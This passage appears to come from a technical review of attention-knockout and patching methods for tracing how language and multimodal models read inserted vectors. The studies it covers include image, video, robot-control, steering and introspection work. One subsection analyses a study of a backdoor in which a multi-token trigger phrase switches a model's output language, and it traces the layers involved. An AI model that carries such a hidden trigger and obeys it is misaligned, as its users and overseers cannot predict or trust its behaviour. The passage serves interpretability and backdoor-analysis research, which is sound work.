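Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found in *Don't Lose Focus* that steering can redirect attention with serious consequences. They studied a method that adds a fixed vector $r$ to a head's queries. This changes the score of key $k_j$ by an amount proportional to $r \cdot k_j$, so attention shifts whenever the change differs between keys. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens normally received 80% of the attention, and steering often moved attention from these tokens to the rest. In one maths problem, the steered model wrote that the prompt didn't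 give the price of a pizza, although it did.

Luo and colleagues then removed the parts of the steering vector most responsible for this shift, in the 20% of heads most prone to it. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct; GSM8K is a test of school maths.

| | HellaSwag | GSM8K | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 70.5 | 75.2 | 46.1 |
| Ordinary query steering | 38.3 | 22.5 | 66.1 |
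| Steering with less diversion | 65.2 | 66.6 | 65.9 |

The correction recovered about 84% of the loss on both HellaSwag and GSM8K, while the model stayed almost as truthful as with ordinary steering.

These findings are compatible. Adding a vector to the queries can act only through attention scores, so freezing those scores would remove its whole effect. The vectors that Cheng and colleagues used enter the residual stream and can also act through values and MLPs. The studies also measured different outcomes. The 8.83% refers to the intended behaviour, while the losses in the table are side effects. The content of a vector could produce the intended behaviour while the diversion causes most of the side effects.

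The same could be true of a compression embedding, so an experimenter who freezes the attention patterns should measure both reconstruction and HellaSwag accuracy. However, a frozen pattern may not suit the altered values it is applied to, so freezing it can itself put the model in an unfamiliar state.

### Where information is held and where it moves

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a well-known form of activation patching. They ran a model on a factual statement and stored its internal states, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's embeddings so that it no longer gave the correct answer. They then repeated the noisy run, copying back one stored state at a time. A state that restored the answer held enough of the missing information.

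Patching shows where information is held, but not which positions read it or when. A fact can stay in one position's residual stream for ten layers before any other position attends to it, and patching may have a strong effect at all ten. Knockout tests the reads directly, but it doesn't show what the reading position does with the information. With an inserted embedding, we already know where the information starts, so it is natural to begin by testing the reads.

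Patching every text position at once is equivalent to a cumulative cut, provided both runs use the same position numbers. If the text's streams after layer $k$ in the disturbed run are replaced with those from a run without the vector, the rest of the computation is the same as in a forward cumulative cut through layer $k$. Copying the disturbed streams into a run without the vector reproduces a reverse cut from layer $k+1$. Patching therefore adds information only when it covers only some of the positions or components. For example, copying back only the passage's streams after layer 8 would show whether the harm was already in the passage by then or lay in the ending's streams.

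### Removing an effect and restoring it

The direction of patching also matters. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, distinguish noising from denoising. Noising puts a component's activation from a different input into a normal run, which tests whether the behaviour needs that component. Denoising puts the component's normal activation into a run on the different input, which tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour.

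Knockout has an equivalent of denoising that the usual schedules leave out. The experimenter cuts every layer and reopens one, instead of cutting one and leaving the others open. The two approaches can give sharply different results when the model reads a harmful vector twice.

| How the reads do harm | Cut one, leave the rest open | Cut all, reopen one |
|---|---|---|
| Either read is enough | All the harm remains | All the harm returns |
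| Both reads are needed | The harm disappears | No harm returns |
| Each read does half | Half the harm remains | Half the harm returns |

With 32 layers, this takes 32 more runs, and it locates redundant reads that single-layer cuts miss. However, a reopened late read isn't quite the same as in the full run, because the text tokens now attend to the vector for the first time at that layer. Their queries may differ without the earlier reads, so a lack of harm shows only that the late read can't cause harm alone.

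### Gradient shortcuts

Patching every component separately soon becomes expensive. Testing a cut in each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads on 512 questions with four endings takes about 2.1 million forward passes. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate based on gradients:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \left(n_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{old}}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

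where $n_{\text{old}}$ is a component's activation in the normal run, $n_{\text{new}}$ is its replacement and $\mathcal{L}$ is the outcome measure. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component at once. The estimate assumes that the outcome changes in a straight line as the activation changes, and Kramár and colleagues found two common situations in which this assumption hides important components.

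Saturated attention is one case where a gradient estimate of a knockout's effect fails. If a head puts 99.9% of its weight on one position, a small change in the score barely changes the weight, so the gradient is almost zero. By the gradient estimate, lowering the score by 10 would reduce the weight by only 0.01, but the actual reduction is 0.96. The estimate is unusable for a complete score cut, because the change in the score is infinite. Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after it. The same correction works for a knockout.

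Gradient estimates can also fail because of cancellation. Suppose a component raises the outcome by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.8 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by only 4%, the estimated total is $5 - 4.992 = 0.008$, which is 25 times too small. Self-repair creates this kind of opposition between direct and indirect effects. In one test on Pythia-12B, two of the neurons with the worst estimates had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

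Kramár and colleagues reduce these misses by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, which disrupts the cancellation, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer. Averaging over many prompts also helps, since the effects seldom cancel on all of them.

The experimenter can easily detect a false alarm by actually cutting the highest-ranked heads and seeing that nothing happens. A missed head is harder to find, so Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and use the results to put an upper limit on the effect of any they missed.

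## Whether other inserted vectors are also read in the early layers

Tarasov and colleagues traced the harm from compression embeddings to the early layers of three models, but all their vectors came from similar optimisation procedures and were placed at the start of the text. Other researchers have applied attention knockout to image patches, video frames and trigger phrases, or have studied vectors added to the residual stream at a few tokens. Early reads matter in some of these cases, but in others blocking them does little harm, or the important reads happen in the middle layers.

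The comparison is rough because most of these experiments looked for cuts that broke correct answers, while Tarasov and colleagues looked for cuts that repaired damaged ones.

### Image patches

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) blocked question tokens from attending to image patches in four LLaVA models. Their main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13b, which has 40 layers. They used six types of question about photographs, such as whether a door is made of wood or metal, and kept only questions the model answered correctly. They blocked attention in nine layers at a time and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer.

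Centring the window on layers 0 to 4 reduced the probability by about 60% on average. Centring it around layer 10 also reduced the probability, by about 21% for four of the question types and by less for the other two. These layer numbers mark the middle of each window, so the cuts extend to about layer 8 for the first drop and about layer 14 for the second. A window centred on layer 0 covers only about five layers, so the early drop did not come from cutting more layers than elsewhere.

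Zhang and colleagues blocked the patches showing the objects in the question separately from the rest of the image. Blocking the other patches accounted for most of the first drop, and blocking the object patches for most of the second. They conclude that general information about the whole picture reaches the question's tokens first, and details of the relevant objects reach them later. The evidence for the later stage is stronger. Objects usually cover less than half of a photograph, so blocking the other patches probably cut more edges. That could explain their larger effect in the early layers, but not the object patches' larger effect around layer 10. The main experiments also lack a control that cuts the same number of unrelated edges.

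Blocking the last position from reading the image directly made little difference for most question types. Blocking it from reading the question in the middle layers lowered the probability by up to about 30% for questions like the one about the door. The image information therefore seems to reach the answer through the question's tokens, much as Suharitdamrong and colleagues found for audio and video.

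Anyone reusing this method should check the direction of the mask. In Zhang and colleagues' printed formula, the row belongs to the image and the column to the question. The question comes after the image, so the causal mask already blocks those edges and the printed formula would change nothing. Their results show that the code must have blocked the intended edges.

The evidence above doesn't concern harm. Huynh and colleagues studied the harm from irrelevant images, which is a closer parallel to the compression embedding, and repaired it far more often by cutting reads in the middle layers than in the early ones. Harm from an inserted embedding therefore doesn't always come mainly from early reads.

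Image patches can also read one another, whereas a single inserted vector has no other inserted vectors to read. Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) studied these reads in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, using models that combine an image encoder with the 32-layer language model Vicuna-7B. At every layer, they trained a linear classifier to identify what each patch shows. They then chose photographs in which the classifier confused two classes, for example by labelling part of a ceiling as sky.

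When Wu and colleagues stopped all image patches from reading the patches labelled as sky, the errors disappeared at earlier layers than usual. When they blocked the patches correctly labelled as ceiling, more errors remained in the middle and late layers. These opposite results are good evidence that the content of the blocked patches matters, although the two groups of patches may differ in size and the comparison uses selected images. They blocked attention at all layers at once, which they acknowledge can't isolate any one layer's contribution. Without blocking, the classifiers improved most sharply in the early layers. This suggests that much of the exchange between patches happens there, but only blocking attention in those layers alone could confirm it.

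### Video frames

A model must combine information across video frames to answer a question about movement or order. Kim, Kim and Han (2025), in *Map the Flow*, fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B on video and gave it eight frames of 144 tokens each. They used nine-layer windows and measured the change in the answer's probability on multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly.

The question's tokens read the video in roughly layers 6 to 20 of 32, and the last position read the question in roughly layers 16 to 25. Blocking reads between frames did the most damage in the early-to-middle layers. When Kim and colleagues blocked all of these reads in the first half of the layers, the model gave wrong answers to between 18.0% and 60.8% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, depending on the task.

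They then tested whether the important connections were enough on their own. They cut every connection between video, question and answer that had seemed unimportant, and left the others open only in the layers where they had mattered. For example, frames could attend to earlier frames only in layers 6 to 15, the question could attend to the video only in layers 6 to 20, and the last position could attend to the question only in layers 16 to 25.

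| Model | All edges | Selected edges only | Same number of edges, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, fine-tuned on video | 51.5 | 51.2 | 40.1 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 55.2 | 57.2 | 22.2 |

The scores are accuracies on TVBench, a test of reasoning about events in videos. The fine-tuned LLaVA model kept almost all of its accuracy with 42% of its attention edges. If the example ranges apply to this model, its question tokens didn't need to attend to the video in the first five layers.

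The random cuts are a weaker control than they appear from the scores. They also remove edges between the words of the question and edges to the start token, which may be an attention sink, so we expect them to do a lot of damage. A better-matched control would keep the same kinds of edges open but move the ranges to different layers.

This result and the early drop for photographs can both be correct, although they seem to conflict. A nine-layer window centred on layer 4 also covers layers 5 to 8, so some of the 60% drop could come from reads that Kim and colleagues did not block. The two findings also use different measures, and a large loss of probability need not change the model's answer.

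The route also depended on how Kim and colleagues phrased the task. With multiple-choice questions, most of the information reaching the last position came from the tokens of the correct option. When they removed the options and asked the model to complete a sentence, the last position read the video directly in the middle layers. In longer answers, the last position increasingly read from the verbs that the model had already written rather than from the video.

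They also traced wrong answers and found that the flow from video to question to the last position looked similar to the flow for correct answers. Finding the layers where a model reads a video therefore doesn't show whether the information is right. Blocking reads between frames made some of the errors less likely and others more likely.

### Separating the prompt from the output

A model can read an inserted vector while it processes the prompt or while it generates output. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked attention separately at each stage in π0.5 and OpenVLA, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. During prompt processing, they blocked attention between the images and the text. During generation, they blocked the tokens that produce the movements from reading either the images or the text.

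The table shows the percentage of 200 attempts that succeeded on each of four sets of simulated tasks. Each cell lists π0.5 first and OpenVLA second. Every cut covers all layers.

| Reads blocked | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5, 58.0 | 96.0, 74.5 | 98.5, 75.5 | 99.5, 74.0 |
| Between images and text, in the prompt | 0.0, 0.0 | 11.5, 0.0 | 77.0, 0.0 | 71.5, 0.0 |
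| Of the text, during generation | 39.0, 0.0 | 96.5, 0.0 | 99.0, 0.0 | 98.0, 0.0 |
| Of the images, during generation | 0.0, 1.0 | 4.0, 16.0 | 0.0, 44.0 | 0.0, 32.5 |
| Between images and text in the prompt, and of the text during generation | 71.5, 0.0 | 10.5, 0.0 | 70.5, 0.0 | 46.0, 0.0 |

π0.5 depends on reading the images directly while it generates movements. This is unlike the LLaVA models, where the last position hardly needed to read the image itself. OpenVLA can still complete some tasks without those direct reads, but it fails completely if the text can't read the images beforehand or if the movement tokens can't read the text. A single cut covering both stages would have missed this difference.

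The results for π0.5 on LIBERO-10 suggest that a drop in success doesn't always mean lost information. Blocking reads between images and text reduced success to zero, but also blocking the movement tokens from reading the text raised it to 71.5%. The model can therefore do most of these tasks without any exchange between images and text in the prompt. The first knockout probably left the text's residual streams in unfamiliar states, which then disrupted the movement tokens. On the other three sets of tasks, adding the second knockout didn't help.

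Shi and colleagues also made cuts that they expected to be harmless. Blocking the instruction during generation lowered π0.5's performance by only 1.3 points on average, compared with 95.9 for blocking the images. Blocking all of the text lowered it by about 13.8 points, going by the figures in the table. The text contains only the instruction, a start token and a newline, so most of that drop probably comes from blocking the start token, the newline or both. The start token may serve as an attention sink. For OpenVLA, the cut expected to be harmless blocked a newline and lowered performance by 0.4 points. Blocking the whole prompt lowered it by 70.5 points, but the two cuts are poorly matched because the newline is a single token.

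When Shi and colleagues blocked π0.5's attention to the images one layer at a time on LIBERO-10, success fell to 4% at the most vulnerable layer, and the damage was concentrated in a narrow range of layers. OpenVLA was vulnerable across broader ranges, and blocking any one of several layers reduced its success rate to zero. Similar models can therefore differ in how many layers are essential for reading the images.

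### A trigger phrase

Kulumba and colleagues studied a backdoor that uses ordinary tokens, but they traced it with the same single-layer, forward and reverse knockout schedules as Tarasov and colleagues. Layers 0 and 17 mattered most, and knocking out attention in only the last layers had no effect.

Kulumba and colleagues subtract English logits from French ones, so a negative value means the model prefers English. The median was about +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. They describe the value in the forward schedule as "deeply negative", which suggests that it fell well below the level of an ordinary English prompt. If so, the knockout did more than remove the trigger, possibly because zeroing the keys and values had side effects. They report no knockout on a prompt with scrambled trigger tokens, which would have measured those side effects.

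Layer 0 may also matter because the model has to assemble the trigger's words from several tokens, which it doesn't have to do for a single inserted vector. The trigger consists of three words of three tokens each. Five of the six possible word orders switched the model to French at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, the complete reversal, did so 69.8% of the time. Shuffling all nine tokens mostly destroyed the effect. The model therefore seems to assemble each word from its tokens before combining the words, as Busigin and Pinter also found for words split into unusual pieces. If the cut at layer 0 stopped the trigger's tokens from attending to one another, it could have prevented this assembly.

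How much of the trigger's signal appears to have reached the last position by layer 3 also depends on the comparison input. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with random noise and then restored the last position's stream at layer 3, they recovered 1% of the effect. When they used common English words instead of noise, they recovered 47%. They suggest that the noise disrupted the later heads that assemble the signal.

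### Vectors added to the residual stream

Two studies added a vector at only one place in the input and asked the model where the change occurred. The model answers from a later position, so attention has to carry the information there. Because the vector was added in only one place, knockout can block attention to that place.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three models a list of ten labelled tokens and added a concept vector to one of them. The model had to give that token's label or answer "none". On average, Qwen3-4B named the right token in 54% of trials, Llama-3.1-8B in 44% and Gemma-3-12B in 66%, compared with 10% for a random choice among the ten.

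Replacing head outputs at the last position with outputs from runs with or without the added vector revealed two groups of heads. Replacing the outputs of 32 heads in the middle layers changed how often the model reported any position. Replacing those of 32 random heads from the same layers had a smaller effect. One or two heads in a later layer helped determine which position the model reported. That layer was 24 of 36 in Qwen, 17 of 32 in Llama and 29 of 48 in Gemma.

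The later heads attended mainly to the token after the altered one. When Zou and colleagues redirected that attention to the token after another candidate, the model most often named that other candidate, although the effect was weaker in Gemma. The altered token's location therefore seems to reach the last position through the token after it. They also changed head outputs, but they didn't block later tokens from attending to the altered token, so their results don't show at which layers the next token read it. Blocking only the next token's attention to the altered token, one layer at a time, would show this.

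In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector to every word in one of nine sentences, mainly in OLMo 3 32B, which has 64 layers. The model identified the altered sentence in 89.6% of trials when they added the vector after layer 0, but in 37.7% when they added it after layer 6. Chance was 11.1%. In both cases, the vector was four times as long as the typical residual stream vector at that layer.

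Adding the vector after layer 6 rules out any reads in layers 1 to 6, so the comparison resembles a forward cumulative cut. The match is inexact because the altered sentence goes through six fewer layers after the change, and the concept vectors differ from layer to layer. A linear classifier at the last position in layer 24 still identified the sentence in 83.1% of trials with the later injection, compared with 99.1% with the earlier one. Most of the location information therefore still reached the last position, but the model used it much less well. Early layers seem to matter, though perhaps more for turning the change into a usable form than for spreading it.

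Rubin and colleagues used attention knockout in a separate experiment with no question in the prompt. They added a random vector after layer 6 and blocked all later tokens outside the altered sentence from reading it in every subsequent layer. The change disappeared completely at those tokens, as it should when a cut covers every layer after the injection. This is a useful check on the code, but it doesn't show which of those layers matter.

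In the same experiment, even networks with random weights spread some of the information to later positions. A classifier identified the altered sentence in 31.5% of trials just after the list and in 21.5% after another 256 tokens, compared with 11.5% and 10.9% without an added vector. Finding a trace of an inserted vector at later positions is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to use it.

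### Comparing the kinds of vector

Only the compression embedding and the trigger phrase have results for both forward and reverse cumulative cuts. For the others, cutting attention in a window of layers or changing a head can show that some layers matter, but not that early reads would be enough without the later ones.

| Vector and study | Model | What the researchers changed | Measure | Layers that mattered | Main control or gap |
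|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression embedding, Tarasov and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and two others | Reads by the text; single, forward and reverse | HellaSwag accuracy, reconstruction | First several | No knockout on a random vector |
| Image patches, Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13b (40) | Reads by the question; nine-layer windows | Probability of the answer | Around 0–4, then around 10 | No equal number of unrelated edges |
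| Image patches, Wu and colleagues | LLaVA-type models (32) | Reads between patches; all layers at once | Classification of patches | Can't be isolated | Correct and incorrect classes compared |
| Video frames, Kim and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-7B (32) and others | Reads by the question; nine-layer windows | Probability, then accuracy | About 6–20 | Random edges; model trained only on images |
| Camera images, Shi and colleagues | π0.5 and OpenVLA | Reads in the prompt and during generation; all layers, then layer by layer | Task success | Narrow range in π0.5, broader in OpenVLA | Cuts to instruction or newline |
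| Trigger phrase, Kulumba and colleagues | Gaperon-8B (32) | Zeroed keys and values; single, forward and reverse | French minus English logits | 0 and 17 | No control for the knockout |
| Vector added to a token, Zou and colleagues | Qwen, Llama and Gemma (36, 32, 48) | Head outputs and attention targets; no edges cut | Reported position | Middle layers, then 24, 17 and 29 | Random heads and random vectors |
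| Vector added to a sentence, Rubin and colleagues | OLMo 3 32B (64) | All reads after layer 6 | Change at later tokens | Not tested | Few trials |

Some of the differences probably come from how researchers make the vectors. They optimise a compression embedding for a frozen model, whereas the LLaVA models learned to read projected images during training. Kim and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that such training matters. Blocking reads between frames in the early-to-middle layers harmed the model they had fine-tuned on video, but mostly didn't affect the same model before fine-tuning.

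Training can also change how a model uses information that already reaches the right position. When a vector was added after layer 0 of OLMo, a classifier could identify the altered sentence in 98.3% of trials once the model had trained on 8.4 billion tokens. The model's own answers were still at chance at that point, and reached 89.6% accuracy only by the end of training.

The vector's direction also matters, but the evidence is mixed. In Zou and colleagues' study, models given random vectors of the same length named the altered token correctly less often than chance. OLMo still answered correctly 32.6% of the time with random vectors added after layer 6, compared with 42.8% for concept vectors. The results may differ because Zou's models could answer "none", while Rubin and colleagues scored only the nine sentence numbers.

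It is harder to judge how much the vector's position matters, because none of these studies moved the same vector to different places and repeated the knockout. There are still good reasons to expect an effect. The compression embedding comes before all of the text, so anything the text tokens read from it in the early layers can spread widely. It also occupies the usual position of the attention sink. In the LLaVA models, a system prompt comes before the image and can serve as the sink instead. The trigger comes at the end of the prompt, and the model makes its prediction at the trigger's last token.

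Position also affects what an image patch's representation contains. Under the ordinary causal mask, the first patch can't attend to the rest of the image. When Wu and colleagues trained a model in which patches could also attend to later patches, classification of the first patch improved by 14.35 points, and the gain shrank for later patches. This result doesn't show at which layers the question tokens attend to a patch.

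The evidence that the task matters is stronger, because several studies changed the task while keeping the model and the kind of vector the same. Removing the answer options made the last position read the video directly. Blocking the text during generation hurt π0.5 badly on LIBERO-10 but hardly at all on the other three sets of tasks. However, changing the task altered the route and the size of the effect more clearly than its depth. Across the six types of question about photographs, the two drops came at similar layers even though their sizes varied.

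No single explanation accounts for the whole pattern, and the compression embedding differs from the image patches in all three respects at once. Three other kinds of inserted embedding could help to separate them, although none of the studies in the table tests these:

- A soft prompt also stands before the text and comes from optimisation on a frozen model, but it serves a different task. If its important reads were early too, the task would be a less likely explanation.
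- A retrieval embedding, which a separate encoder computes from a document, is made much like an image patch but can occupy a single position at the front.
- A continuous thought is a hidden state that a model feeds back to itself as its next input in place of a word. It comes after the prompt, and the model has usually trained to read it.

An even more direct test would use compression embeddings alone. For the same passage and model, an experimenter could optimise one embedding for the front of the input and another for a position after a system prompt, then run forward and reverse cuts on both. If early reads caused the harm only for the embedding at the front, its position would be the likely reason.
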